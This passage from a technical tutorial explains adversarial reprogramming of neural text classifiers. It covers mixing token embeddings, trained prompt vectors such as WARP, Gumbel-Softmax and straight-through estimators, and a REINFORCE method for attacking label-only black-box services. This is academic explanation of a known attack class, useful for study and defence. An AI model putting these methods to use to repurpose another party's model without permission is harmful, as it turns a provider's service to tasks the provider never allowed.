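where $e(j)$ is the embedding of token $j$. For the b in "abc", this is roughly 0.85 times the embedding of "who" plus 0.12 times that of "where", with small contributions from the other two words. With embeddings of 256 numbers, mixing 1,205 words takes about 308,000 multiplications per position, and after that the victim runs once. Every step has a derivative, so the gradient reaches $\theta$.

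Averaging over discrete choices works only if the model can compute with the average. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* gives source code as a case where this fails, because an average of two programs cannot be compiled and run. Text classifiers can compute with averages because their first step turns tokens into vectors.

The loss of an averaged embedding can differ from the average of the tokens' losses. Suppose there are two tokens, whose embeddings are the numbers −1 and +1, and the loss is $e^2$, where $e$ is the embedding that the victim receives. Each token has a loss of 1, but an even mixture of the two has an embedding of 0 and therefore a loss of 0. An attacker who minimises the loss of the averaged embedding would reach 0, although every text they could send has a loss of 1.

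If $p$ is the probability of the token at +1, the averaged embedding is $2p-1$ and its loss is $(2p-1)^2$. The expected loss is 1 for every $p$, because both tokens are equally bad. The gap between the two is

$$1-(2p-1)^2=4p(1-p).$$

The gap is largest at $p=0.5$ and falls to about 0.04 at $p=0.99$. The gradient also moves an attacker who starts at $p=0.9$, fairly close to a real token, back towards the even mixture, because the averaged loss is lower there.

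The averaged embedding can also give too high a loss. If the loss is $1-e^2$, both tokens have a loss of 0, while the even mixture has a loss of 1. The loss of the averaged embedding equals the average of the tokens' losses if the loss is linear in the embedding, and is too low if the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like $e^2$. The loss of a deep network is usually neither, so the attacker doesn't know in advance whether the value will be too high or too low. This error comes from the same nonlinearity that allows a fixed frame of pixels to reprogram an image classifier.

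Guo and colleagues, whose method also trains on mixtures, warn that some of the texts drawn at the end may fail to fool the model even when the training loss is as low as they wanted. They therefore draw several texts and test them until one works.

Sharper mixtures narrow the gap. The softmax never produces exactly one token, because it always gives every token some weight. An alternative called sparsemax can produce a single token, because it moves the list of scores to the nearest list of probabilities. It turns scores of (4, 3.5, 0, 0) into (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), and the toy example's scores of (4, 2, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0), which is "who". In the toy example the gap is then zero, but so is the derivative, because small changes to the scores no longer change the result. A relaxation therefore has to keep the mixture close to a single token without reaching it, and the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation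 controls this distance with its temperature.

### Training vectors instead of tokens

An attacker who can feed vectors straight into the network can use plain gradient descent, without having to choose tokens. If the embedding 0 is a permitted input, gradient descent finds it, and the attacker achieves a loss of 0.

Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021), in *WARP*, do this with RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters that was trained to fill in missing words. The name is short for "Word-level Adversarial ReProgramming", and the method is close to the frame around the digit. They leave the sentence as it is, insert up to 20 trainable vectors before, between or after its parts, and add a mask token, which marks a missing word. Each class of the new task also has a trainable vector. If $f(x)$ is the vector that the model computes at the mask for input $x$, and $v_y$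 is the vector for class $y$, then

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(v_y\cdot f(x))}{\sum_{c}\exp(v_c\cdot f(x))}.$$

Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss and changes only the prompt vectors and the class vectors. The class vectors replace the label map, but the attacker trains them instead of fixing them in advance. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, so 20 prompt vectors and three class vectors have 23,552 in total, far fewer than any of the vocabulary remappings.

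On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, the method scored 81.6, while retraining all of RoBERTa's weights gave 88.1. Hambardzumyan and colleagues stress that they beat every leaderboard entry that had fewer than 25 million trainable parameters, but part of that lead probably comes from the underlying model. The entry that used adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a frozen network, scored 80.2, but it was built on BERT, an older model that scored only 80.5 with all its weights retrained. When both methods used RoBERTa, adapters averaged 88.3 on the development data and prompt vectors averaged 86.4, though the adapters had about 3 million trainable parameters.

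Even a single prompt vector makes a large difference. The average on the development data was 72.4 with class vectors alone, 78.8 with one prompt vector, 82.1 with eight and 84.8 with twenty.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compare their trained vectors with AutoPrompt (Shin et al., 2020), which searches for a prompt made of real vocabulary tokens. On SST-2, where the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, AutoPrompt's best version used three or six tokens and reached 91.2 per cent on the development data. A single trained vector reached 93.8 per cent. AutoPrompt also failed to produce meaningful results on RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, while the trained vectors succeeded.

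The 2.6-point difference on SST-2 does not isolate the effect of using real tokens, because AutoPrompt adds no trainable parameters and so also lacks trained class vectors. Those vectors reached 89.8 per cent without any prompt. The advantage of free vectors also depends on the amount of data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found no significant difference when both methods used ten prompt tokens and had a few hundred training examples or fewer. A free vector can fit the data in more ways, which probably helps only when there is enough data.

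### Molecules as mixtures of words

*Reprogramming Language Models for Molecular Representation Learning* (Vinod, Chen and Das, 2020) applies the same idea to tokens that have no counterpart in English. It reprograms classifiers trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. The new tasks are to predict whether a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, is toxic and whether it kills microbes. In the toxicity task, "positive" stands for toxic and "negative" for non-toxic.

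Each amino acid gets an embedding built from the victim's word embeddings:

$$v_t\approx V_S\,\theta_t.$$

Here $V_S$ is the matrix of word embeddings, with one column per word, and $\theta_t$ holds the weight of each word in the new token $t$. Most of the weights should be zero, so that every amino acid is a combination of a few words. Finding such combinations is called dictionary learning. Vinod and colleagues alternate between k-SVD, an algorithm that searches for sparse weights that reproduce the new embeddings, and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to lower the victim's loss on the peptides.

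The result is a substitution table, like the simplest program for text, but each entry is a blend of words. The attacker uses the same blends during and after training, so there is no mismatch between averaged tokens in training and real tokens afterwards.

For toxicity, Vinod and colleagues report 89.34 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for a network trained from scratch. For antimicrobial activity, they report 90.01 per cent, compared with 88.0 per cent. Always guessing the more common class would give 82.73 per cent for toxicity, which makes that result less impressive. Their tables also list several runs with the same victim model and the same amount of training data that scored between 85.61 and 87.89 per cent.

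They also claim an advantage when training data is scarce. With 6,000 training peptides, the reprogrammed classifier scored 62.98 per cent on toxicity and the network trained from scratch scored 49.62 per cent. Always guessing the same class would score well above both, so this comparison is weak evidence of which method is more useful with limited data. The result with 7,000 peptides is better evidence, with scores of 86.23 and 82.78 per cent respectively, although the network trained from scratch still did no better than guessing.

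### Access to the embedding layer

Trained vectors have to enter the network after the embedding lookup, so the attacker needs to run the model or find a provider that accepts vectors. Vinod and colleagues call their setting "semi-black box" because they don't change the victim's weights, but their attack needs the victim's gradients, so it is white-box in the sense used here. *WARP* also requires access to the network's last layer, which its class vectors replace.

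These requirements rule out most of the theft that Elsayed and colleagues describe, but the model's owner can meet them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep one frozen model in memory and use it for many tasks, even in the same batch. For 100 tasks with 20 prompt vectors and three classes each, the provider would store about 2.4 million extra numbers, compared with 35.5 billion for 100 fully retrained copies of RoBERTa-large.

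### How much an attacker loses by using real tokens

Measuring how much discreteness hurts optimisation requires comparing tokens with vectors on the same objective, model and inputs. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, comes close to this. Its models are small chatbots instead of classifiers, but the choice between tokens and vectors is the same.

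Akar starts with a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. This one makes the model answer in German. Akar then looks for a 20-token suffix to an English prompt that produces nearly the same activations without the steering vector. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, measured in four layers. The soft version trains 20 free vectors by gradient descent for 150 steps. The discrete version runs for 250 steps. Each step uses the gradient to propose 512 candidate suffixes with one token changed, tests them and keeps the best.

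The table gives the percentage of 30 prompts that the model answered in German. The strength is the factor by which Akar multiplies the steering vector when computing the target.

| Model | Strength | Soft suffix | Discrete suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 96.67 | 53.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 93.33 | 80.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 93.33 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 70.00 | 96.7 |

At a strength of 1.0, the soft suffix does better than the discrete suffix by 13 prompts out of 30 on Gemma and by 4 on Qwen. Akar concludes that the search over discrete tokens is a limitation. At a strength of 2.0, the soft suffix's advantage shrinks to 2 prompts on Gemma, and the discrete suffix is better by 8 on Qwen. Akar attributes the Qwen result to empty outputs, which probably occur because the target pushes the activations to values that the model can't turn into text.

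This reversal is possible because a suffix with a lower loss does not always work better. The free vectors can copy the embeddings of the best discrete suffix, so their lowest possible loss is never higher than the lowest loss over tokens, and Akar did find lower losses with soft suffixes. But a low loss means that the activations are close to the target, and at a strength of 2.0 the target was apparently a poor one for Qwen. A discrete suffix may have worked better because it only partly matched that target.

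The difference nearly disappears if each method is judged at the better of the two strengths. Soft suffixes succeed on 29 prompts with Gemma and 28 with Qwen, while discrete suffixes succeed on 26 with Gemma and 29 with Qwen. The samples are small, and most runs used a single random seed. When Akar repeated the discrete search on Gemma with more precise arithmetic at a strength of 1.0, success rose from 53.33 to 70 per cent, which is within the normal variation between seeds according to the thesis. The figures also cover only one search method, and a better one might find better tokens.

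The discrete search takes more computation. At 512 candidates per step, it tests about 128,000 suffixes for each prompt, whereas optimising the soft suffix takes 150 gradient steps.

### Rounding vectors to the nearest tokens

Vectors take little compute to train, but they can stop working when each one is replaced with the nearest real token. When Akar did this with the soft suffixes, the resulting text produced no German answers.

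The token nearest to a good vector need not be a good token. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the loss is $100x^2+y^2$, so that the best vector is (0, 0). A token at (0.5, 0) is 0.5 away and has a loss of 25, while a token at (0, 2) is four times as far away but has a loss of only 4. Distance weights all directions equally, but the network may be much more sensitive to some than to others. An attacker who replaces the vectors at 20 positions with their nearest tokens makes 20 such errors at once, and later layers combine them.

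*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) considers what happens when trained prompt vectors are rounded to their nearest tokens. Each token is the nearest one throughout a region around it, so, apart from degenerate cases, infinitely many trained prompts round to the same text. Vectors in the same region can make a model behave quite differently, and rounding discards the differences between them.

In practice, training often doesn't move a vector out of the region where it started. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) finds that, across six language models, 84 to 100 per cent of trained prompt vectors are still closest to their starting token. Yet in one test, the trained prompt closed 78 per cent of the gap between a student model and its teacher, compared with 2 per cent for the random prompt it started from. Rounding would return most vectors to their starting tokens and probably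 lose most of that improvement.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues found no meaningful words near their prompt vectors either. Some class vectors were easier to interpret. For instance, the vector for negative reviews was close to "defective" and the one for contradiction to "Unless". This may be because a class vector is compared directly with the model's prediction for a missing word, while a prompt vector passes through every layer first.

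Rounding does not always fail. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trains prompt vectors for a model that processes both images and text, then replaces each vector with the nearest text token. On six of eight datasets, the model performed better with the rounded prompt than without a trained prompt. This is an easier test than matching the trained vectors, but it shows that the nearest tokens can carry useful information. Replacing the vectors with the nearest pieces of images worked less well and produced no usable output on three datasets.

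How much rounding hurts performance depends partly on how far the trained values are from discrete ones. *Differentiable Virtual-Slot Partitioning for Adaptive Tokenization in Vision Transformers* (2026) relaxes yes-or-no decisions about how to divide up an image into numbers between 0 and 1. Most of these numbers are already 0 or 1 when training ends, and rounding the rest slightly improved accuracy on all nine models tested, by up to 0.74 points. Words are harder than yes-or-no decisions because there are thousands of them, and unconstrained vectors need not end up near any of them. An attacker who must send text therefore has to bring the mixtures of tokens close to single tokens during training, while gradient descent can still correct the resulting errors.

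## Gumbel-Softmax: sampling tokens so that gradients pass through

Gumbel-Softmax pushes mixtures towards single tokens by adding random noise to the program's scores and then applying a softmax with an adjustable temperature. Two groups published the idea independently in November 2016. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) gave it its usual name in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) called it "Concrete", a contraction of "continuous" and "discrete", in *The Concrete Distribution*. Both build on the Gumbel-max trick, an older method of drawing one item from a list.

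### Drawing a token with Gumbel noise

Suppose a program gives three words the probabilities π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). To draw one of them, the Gumbel-max trick takes the logarithm of each probability, adds an independent random number to each, and outputs the word with the largest total:

$$s=\arg\max_j\,(\log\pi_j+g_j)$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution. Software generates each one by drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing $g=-\log(-\log u)$. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution's mean as about 0.58 and its variance as about 1.64, so the standard deviation is about 1.28.

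Suppose the noise is (0.2, 1.1, −0.3). The logarithms of the probabilities are (−0.69, −1.20, −1.61), so the totals are (−0.49, −0.10, −1.91). The second word has the largest total and is selected, even though the first is more probable. With the noise drawn at random each time, each word is selected with exactly the probability that the program gave it.

The proof is short. Let $E_j=-\log u_j$, so that $g_j=-\log E_j$ and each total equals $-\log(E_j/\pi_j)$. The largest total then belongs to the word with the smallest $E_j/\pi_j$. Since $u_j$ is uniform, the probability that $E_j$ exceeds $x$ is $e^{-x}$, and the probability that $E_j/\pi_j$ exceeds $x$ is $e^{-\pi_j x}$. These ratios behave like random waiting times, and the word with the shortest wait wins. In the example, the waits are 1.64, 1.11 and 6.75. Word $j$ wins if its wait ends at some time $x$ and all the others last longer.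 Adding up over every possible $x$ gives

$$P(j\text{ wins})=\int_0^\infty \pi_j e^{-\pi_j x}\prod_{m\neq j}e^{-\pi_m x}\,dx=\pi_j\int_0^\infty e^{-x}\,dx=\pi_j,$$

where the second step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1.

Drawing a token this way takes one random number for each vocabulary entry, or 1,205 per position for the question classifier, while the usual method takes only one. But the noise is separate from the scores and does not depend on $\theta$, so an attacker can hold it fixed and differentiate every other step except the choice of the largest total, which still lacks a useful derivative.

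### Replacing the largest total with a softmax

Gumbel-Softmax replaces that step with a softmax, after dividing the totals by a positive temperature τ:

$$y_j=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_m\exp\big((\log\pi_m+g_m)/\tau\big)}$$

The result is a list of weights that sum to 1. With the probabilities and noise from the example, the weights are:

| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word |
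|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

As τ approaches 0, the weights approach the one-hot vector of the word that the Gumbel-max trick would draw. When τ is very large, the weights are nearly equal across all words.

Dividing by τ does not change the order of the totals, so the second word has the largest weight at every temperature. Maddison and colleagues prove that, at any temperature, the chance that a word gets the largest weight equals its probability. So if an attacker trains with mixtures and later draws real tokens, the word with the largest weight in a mixture has the same distribution as the word the program will output, which is not guaranteed with free prompt vectors.

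The victim model then receives the average of the word embeddings with these weights. Because of the noise, each pass uses a different blend instead of the same (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and at low temperatures most of the weight in each blend falls on one word. Training therefore averages the loss over many approximate tokens. This average is much closer to the expected loss over real strings than the loss of one averaged embedding would be.

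### The gradient of one draw

Backpropagation through the victim gives a slope $c_j$ for each word, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to that word's weight. The softmax then converts these slopes into derivatives for the program's scores $h_j$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}=\frac{y_j}{\tau}\Big(c_j-\sum_m y_m c_m\Big)$$

The sum is the weighted average of the slopes. Gradient descent raises the scores of words with below-average slopes and lowers the scores of words with above-average slopes. The formula can use $h_j$ in place of $\log\pi_j$ because the two differ by the same constant for every word, which doesn't change the softmax.

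Suppose the slopes in the example are (1, 2, 0), so moving weight to the third word would lower the loss most. At τ = 1, the derivatives are about (−0.17, 0.30, −0.13), so a gradient step lowers the second word's score and raises the other two. At τ = 0.1, they are about (−0.20, 0.20, 0.00), with the third smaller than a millionth. The third word now gets almost no gradient because its weight is almost zero. It would get a useful gradient only in a draw where the noise favours it.

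In the vocabulary remapping, $h_i$ is the sum of $k$ rows of $\theta$, so each of those rows receives the derivative for $h_i$ unchanged. If the same letter appears at the same place in several windows, its row receives the sum of the derivatives from those windows.

### Choosing a temperature

Two equally likely words are enough to show the trade-off. If the score of one word rises slightly, its probability rises by 0.25 times as much. Gumbel-Softmax estimates this rate as $y(1-y)/\tau$, where $y$ is the word's weight in the mixture. Over many draws, the estimates have the following averages and standard deviations:

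| Temperature | Average estimate (true value 0.25) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 2.03 |

At τ = 1, the estimates are steady but a third too low. At τ = 0.01, the average is right, but single estimates are nearly useless. In about 98 per cent of draws, one word has more than 99 per cent of the weight, and the estimate is usually close to zero. If the two words are nearly tied, the estimate can reach 25. Averaging can remove this noise, but τ = 0.01 needs more than 700 times as many draws as τ = 1 for the same precision.

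An estimate that is too low by a constant factor would only slow training down, but the victim's response to mixtures causes a more serious error. In the earlier example with embeddings of −1 and +1 and a loss of $e^2$, real tokens have a loss of 1 and their plain average has a loss of 0. With Gumbel-Softmax and equal probabilities, the average loss is 0.33 at τ = 1 and about 0.90 at τ = 0.1. Training therefore still favours equal probabilities over either real token, but the false advantage in loss shrinks from 0.67 to about 0.10.

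The bias can grow when one relaxed choice feeds into another. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) compares estimated and exact gradients in simulations with random choices at successive time steps. The average estimate stays close to the exact gradient at τ = 0.1, but at τ = 1 it drifts further away with every step, even though the individual estimates vary little. The vocabulary remapping draws its tokens independently, so its errors don't build up this way inside the program, but the victim's later layers still combine the mixtures from all positions.

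A common compromise is annealing, which starts at a high temperature and lowers it during training. The early gradients are steady and reach many words, and the later ones are closer to those of real tokens. In one of their experiments, Jang and colleagues set the temperature at training step $t$ to

$$\tau=\max(0.5,\,e^{-rt}),$$

with $r$ equal to 0.00001 or 0.0001. The temperature starts at 1 and reaches its floor of 0.5 after about 69,000 or 6,900 steps. They report that a variety of schedules worked well, and in another experiment they kept the temperature at 1 throughout. Maddison and colleagues used fixed temperatures in all their experiments and did not find annealing important. The final temperature probably matters more than the path to it.

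### Real tokens forward, relaxed gradients backward

The straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax gives the victim a real token during training. It draws the noise as before and passes on the one-hot vector $D$ of the word with the largest total. The backward pass then uses the derivative of the mixture instead:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial h}\approx\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}$$

In the example, the victim receives only the second word, so the loss is the true loss of a text that the attacker could send. The slopes $c_j$ are computed from that input. The gradient formula still uses the mixture weights, which are (0.37, 0.54, 0.09) if τ is 1, so all three words get a gradient.

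Maddison and colleagues point out that nobody had shown straight-through gradients to be the gradients of any loss. Gradients from ordinary relaxed samples are biased for the real-token problem, but they are correct on average for the relaxed one, so gradient descent is at least minimising a known loss.

Jang and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks with images of handwritten digits. In the first, a network predicted the lower half of a digit from the upper half, using two layers of 20 discrete choices. In the second, a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, encoded each digit as 20 choices. Each choice in both tasks had ten options. The table gives the test losses (lower is better). REINFORCE uses no derivatives of the later network, and MuProp is a variant of it that uses a gradient to reduce noise. "Plain straight-through" uses the derivative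 of the probabilities, without Gumbel noise.

| Method | Completing digits | Encoding digits |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 73.1 | 110.6 |
| MuProp | 63.0 | 107.0 |
| Plain straight-through | 61.8 | 110.9 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | 59.7 | 107.8 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 59.0 | 101.5 |

Ordinary Gumbel-Softmax had the lowest loss on both tasks, even though the networks were trained on mixtures and tested with one-hot choices. However, choosing between ten options is much easier than choosing between 1,205 words. On similar generative models, Maddison and colleagues found that the relaxation was generally better than VIMCO, a refined method of the REINFORCE family, for models with non-linear layers, but worse for linear ones.

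*Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on fast image generators that produce discrete tokens, analyses the bias of the plain averaged embedding and of straight-through Gumbel-Softmax when the loss is smooth. The averaged embedding has only a second-order bias, which depends on the variance of the embeddings around their average. This matches the example with embeddings of −1 and +1, where the gap of $4p(1-p)$ is exactly that variance. In the same analysis, straight-through Gumbel-Softmax has a first-order bias, which does not vanish even when nearly all the probability is on one token. An attacker who uses it to have the victim process real tokens during training therefore gets a less accurate gradient.

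### Reducing the bias or the noise

Later estimators are designed to improve one side of the trade-off without making the other much worse. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) compares several of them and introduces two new ones.

Gumbel-Rao, which Paulus and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces the noise of the straight-through version. It first draws the token, then draws several sets of Gumbel noise that would all have led to that token, and averages their relaxed derivatives. The victim still runs only once, because its input is the same for every set. In theory, averaging lowers the gradient's variance without changing its mean. Wang and Bui report that Gumbel-Rao takes around three times as long to run as the other estimators.

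ReinMax, from 2023, reduces the bias. The exact gradient depends on differences in loss between pairs of tokens, and computing them all would require running the victim once for every token. Plain straight-through, at a temperature of 1, in effect estimates each difference from the slope at the drawn token. With embeddings of −1 and +1 and a loss of $e^2$, the slope at −1 is −2 and the distance to the other token is 2, so the estimated difference is −4, while the true difference is 0. ReinMax in effect averages the slopes at the two tokens, −2 and 2, which gives the correct difference of 0. It is exact for any quadratic loss and needs only one pass through the network.

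However, ReinMax is noisier than straight-through. On a small variational autoencoder, Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.400 for ReinMax and 2.733 for straight-through. They traced the difference to a term in ReinMax that depends on the randomly drawn token. Replacing that token with the most probable one lowered the standard deviation to 2.873, but it added so much bias that the method stopped working.

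The paper's own estimators, ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV, keep the random token and reduce the noise in other ways. ReinMax-Rao applies Gumbel-Rao's averaging to the noisy term. ReinMax-CV uses a control variate, a correlated quantity whose random error cancels part of the original error. Both have more bias than ReinMax in practice, but they outperformed it in training variational autoencoders. Those autoencoders were small and had few options per choice, so the results are weak evidence of how much a vocabulary remapping with thousands of words would gain.

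### Training the vocabulary remapping

Neekhara and colleagues used ordinary Gumbel-Softmax with annealing for their white-box attack. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of eight padded examples, such as eight surnames with their languages.
2. Compute the probabilities $\pi_i$ for each position from $\theta$, with $k=5$.
3. Draw a new Gumbel number for every position and every word in $V_S$, and compute the mixtures $y_i$ at the current temperature.
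4. Multiply the mixtures by the victim's embedding matrix, and run the rest of the victim as usual.
5. Look up the victim's label that stands for each correct answer, and compute the cross-entropy loss, $-\log P\big(f_L^{-1}(l_t)\mid y_1,\dots,y_N\big)$. For a Portuguese surname, $f_L^{-1}(l_t)$ is "human".
6. Backpropagate through the victim, the embeddings and the mixtures to $\theta$, and update only $\theta$.

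The updates use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. In their supplement, Neekhara and colleagues give learning rates of 0.01 for LSTM victims and 0.005 for bidirectional LSTMs and convolutional networks. They trained every program for 500 epochs, or passes through the training data, then tested the version that had the highest accuracy on separate validation data.

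The temperature started at 2 in all fifteen white-box experiments and fell in a straight line to its final value, over 5 epochs for LSTMs and 15 for the other victims. The final values were:

| New task | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, 5 languages | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Questions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Arabic tweets (all three original tasks) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

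The annealing took only 1 to 3 per cent of the planned training. For surnames and the convolutional question classifier, for example, the temperature fell by 0.12 per epoch and reached 0.2 after 15 epochs. With 3,632 training surnames in batches of eight, the annealing lasted about 6,800 of 227,000 updates. The temperature stayed at its final value for the rest of the training.

### When the program has to output real tokens

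After training, the attacker removes the noise and replaces each mixture in the program with an actual token drawn from the corresponding $\pi_i$. Accuracy can then fall, because the victim model may have produced the right labels only for mixtures.

Suppose again that a program chooses between two tokens with embeddings of −1 and +1, and that the victim gives the right label only if the embedding lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A program that keeps the tokens equally likely then has these accuracies:

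| Input to the victim | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the two embeddings | 100% |
| Gumbel-Softmax, τ = 2 | 80% |
| Gumbel-Softmax, τ = 1 | 50% |
| Gumbel-Softmax, τ = 0.5 | 27% |
| Gumbel-Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 5% |
| Real tokens | 0% |

An attacker who stopped at τ = 2 would have a program that seems to work well but never produces a successful text. At τ = 0.1, the training loss shows the failure. If the vocabulary contains a token that gives the right label by itself, the loss then pushes gradient descent strongly towards it.

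Maddison and colleagues observed this kind of failure in their digit-completion networks. Above a certain temperature, the networks began to use intermediate values and performed worse when the choices became discrete. This happens because a mixture can carry more information than a token, and training may come to depend on the extra information. A choice among 1,205 words conveys at most about 10.2 bits, while a list of 1,205 exact weights can convey far more.

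As a conservative guideline, Maddison and colleagues recommend temperatures of at most $1/(n-1)$ for a choice among $n$ options. Below that value, the distribution of mixtures can peak only at single tokens. For the question classifier's vocabulary, the limit would be about 0.0008, far below the 0.2 to 0.5 that Neekhara and colleagues used with that classifier. But gradients at 0.0008 would be extremely erratic, and Maddison and colleagues say that the best temperature has to be found by experiment.

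A moderate final temperature can be enough if the program scores one word far above the others. The noise then rarely changes which word scores highest, and that word gets nearly all the weight even at τ = 0.5. The noise also encourages such large gaps in scores, because a program that needs a precise blend of two words gets a different blend on every pass. Nine of the ten printed surname strings got the right label as real words, which suggests that this worked in at least one case, although the program's final training temperature was 0.2.

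Switching from probabilities to real tokens has also worked in attacks on other kinds of models. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) used Gumbel-Softmax to find inputs that make translation models produce very long outputs. They drew real tokens from the final probabilities, and some translations were 50 times as long as the input.

An attacker who writes a single adversarial text can draw again if the first attempt fails, as Guo and colleagues do. A reprogrammer can do this with training examples but not with new inputs, because without the correct answer they cannot tell which draw succeeded. They can send several draws for the same input and take the most common answer, though this takes more queries. Otherwise, the program has to work with a single string, so the attacker should choose which version to keep by its validation accuracy with real tokens.

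## Training the program when only the answers are visible

Gumbel-Softmax requires the victim's gradients, so it cannot be used against a service that accepts only text and returns only labels. For this black-box setting, Neekhara and colleagues train the vocabulary remapping with REINFORCE. They assume the attacker knows $V_S$. The attacker also needs labelled examples of the new task.

The assumption that the attacker knows $V_S$ is mild for the surname classifier, whose vocabulary has only 90 characters, but stronger for the film-review classifier, whose vocabulary has 10,000 words. An attacker who guessed the word list would waste positions on words outside the victim's vocabulary.

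### A reward for each correct label

The black-box attack treats the program as a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The action here is a whole string $s$, which the program outputs for an input $t$ with probability

$$P_\theta(s\mid t)=\prod_i \pi_i(s_i).$$

The attacker draws a string, sends it to the victim and translates the returned label with the label map. The reward $r(t,s)$ is +1 if the translated label is correct for $t$ and −1 otherwise. The attacker adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average over inputs and draws.

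With these rewards, $J$ is twice the accuracy minus 1, so a program that is right 90 per cent of the time has an expected reward of 0.8. Maximising $J$ therefore directly maximises the accuracy of real strings. This avoids the main weakness of the relaxation, which is the gap between the mixtures used in training and the tokens used afterwards. But each reward carries very little information. A string that almost produces the right label receives the same −1 as one that is nowhere close, and the reward does not show which wrong label the classifier returned.

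### A gradient without the victim's derivatives

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient of $J$ from the drawn strings and their rewards. For one input, the derivation starts from the definition of the expected reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\nabla_\theta\sum_s P_\theta(s\mid t)\,r(t,s)$$

The sum runs over every string that the program could output. Changing $\theta$ changes how often the program outputs a particular string, but not the label that the victim gives that string. Each reward is therefore a constant, and only the probabilities have derivatives:

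$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_s r(t,s)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(s\mid t)$$

This is not yet an average over draws, so the attacker can't estimate it by sampling. The derivative of a logarithm fixes that. Since $\nabla\log P=\nabla P/P$, the attacker can replace $\nabla P$ with $P\,\nabla\log P$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_s P_\theta(s\mid t)\,r(t,s)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(s\mid t)$$

Each string is now weighted by its probability, which makes the sum an expected value. The logarithm also turns the product over positions into a sum:

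$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(t,s)\sum_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_i(s_i)\Big]$$

The victim appears only in $r$, which the method never differentiates, so the same formula would work if the victim were a set of hand-written rules.

The derivatives that remain are those of the program, which the attacker owns. For the score $h_{i,j}$ of word $j$ at position $i$,

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_i(s_i)}{\partial h_{i,j}}=\begin{cases}1-\pi_i(j) & \text{if the program drew word } j,\\ -\pi_i(j) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

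After a correct answer, the update raises the score of the word drawn at each position and lowers the scores of all the others; after a wrong answer, it does the reverse. The derivatives pass from the scores to the rows of $\theta$ as they do in the white-box attack.

### One position and two words

The estimate is right on average, but an estimate from a single draw can be far off. For example, a program might have one position and two candidate words, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the first word gets the wrong label (reward −1) and the second gets the right one (reward 1), the expected reward is −0.8. The true gradient for the second word's score is the word's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward, or 0.1 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.18.

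If the program draws the first word, the derivative is −0.1 and the reward is −1, so the estimate is 0.1. If it draws the second, the estimate is 0.9. Both estimates have the correct sign, and their expected value is the gradient, 0.18, but their standard deviation is 0.24, which is larger than the gradient.

A common remedy is to subtract a constant $b$, called a baseline, from every reward. This leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

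$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(s\mid t)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_s P_\theta(s\mid t)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The spread does change, and not always for the better:

| Baseline | Estimate after the first word | Estimate after the second word | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| −0.8 (the average reward) | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
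| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

Subtracting the average reward, the usual choice, doubles the noise here. The best baseline is a weighted average, with each reward weighted by the word's probability times its squared derivative. The second word is rare, but its derivative is nine times as large as the first word's, so its reward gets nine times the weight, and the baseline is 0.8.

The average reward is a better baseline for long strings, where the word at any one position often has little effect on the label. If the word has no effect, the average reward is the best baseline for that position. In that case, subtracting the average reward cuts the standard deviation by 40 per cent for a program that is right 90 per cent of the time.

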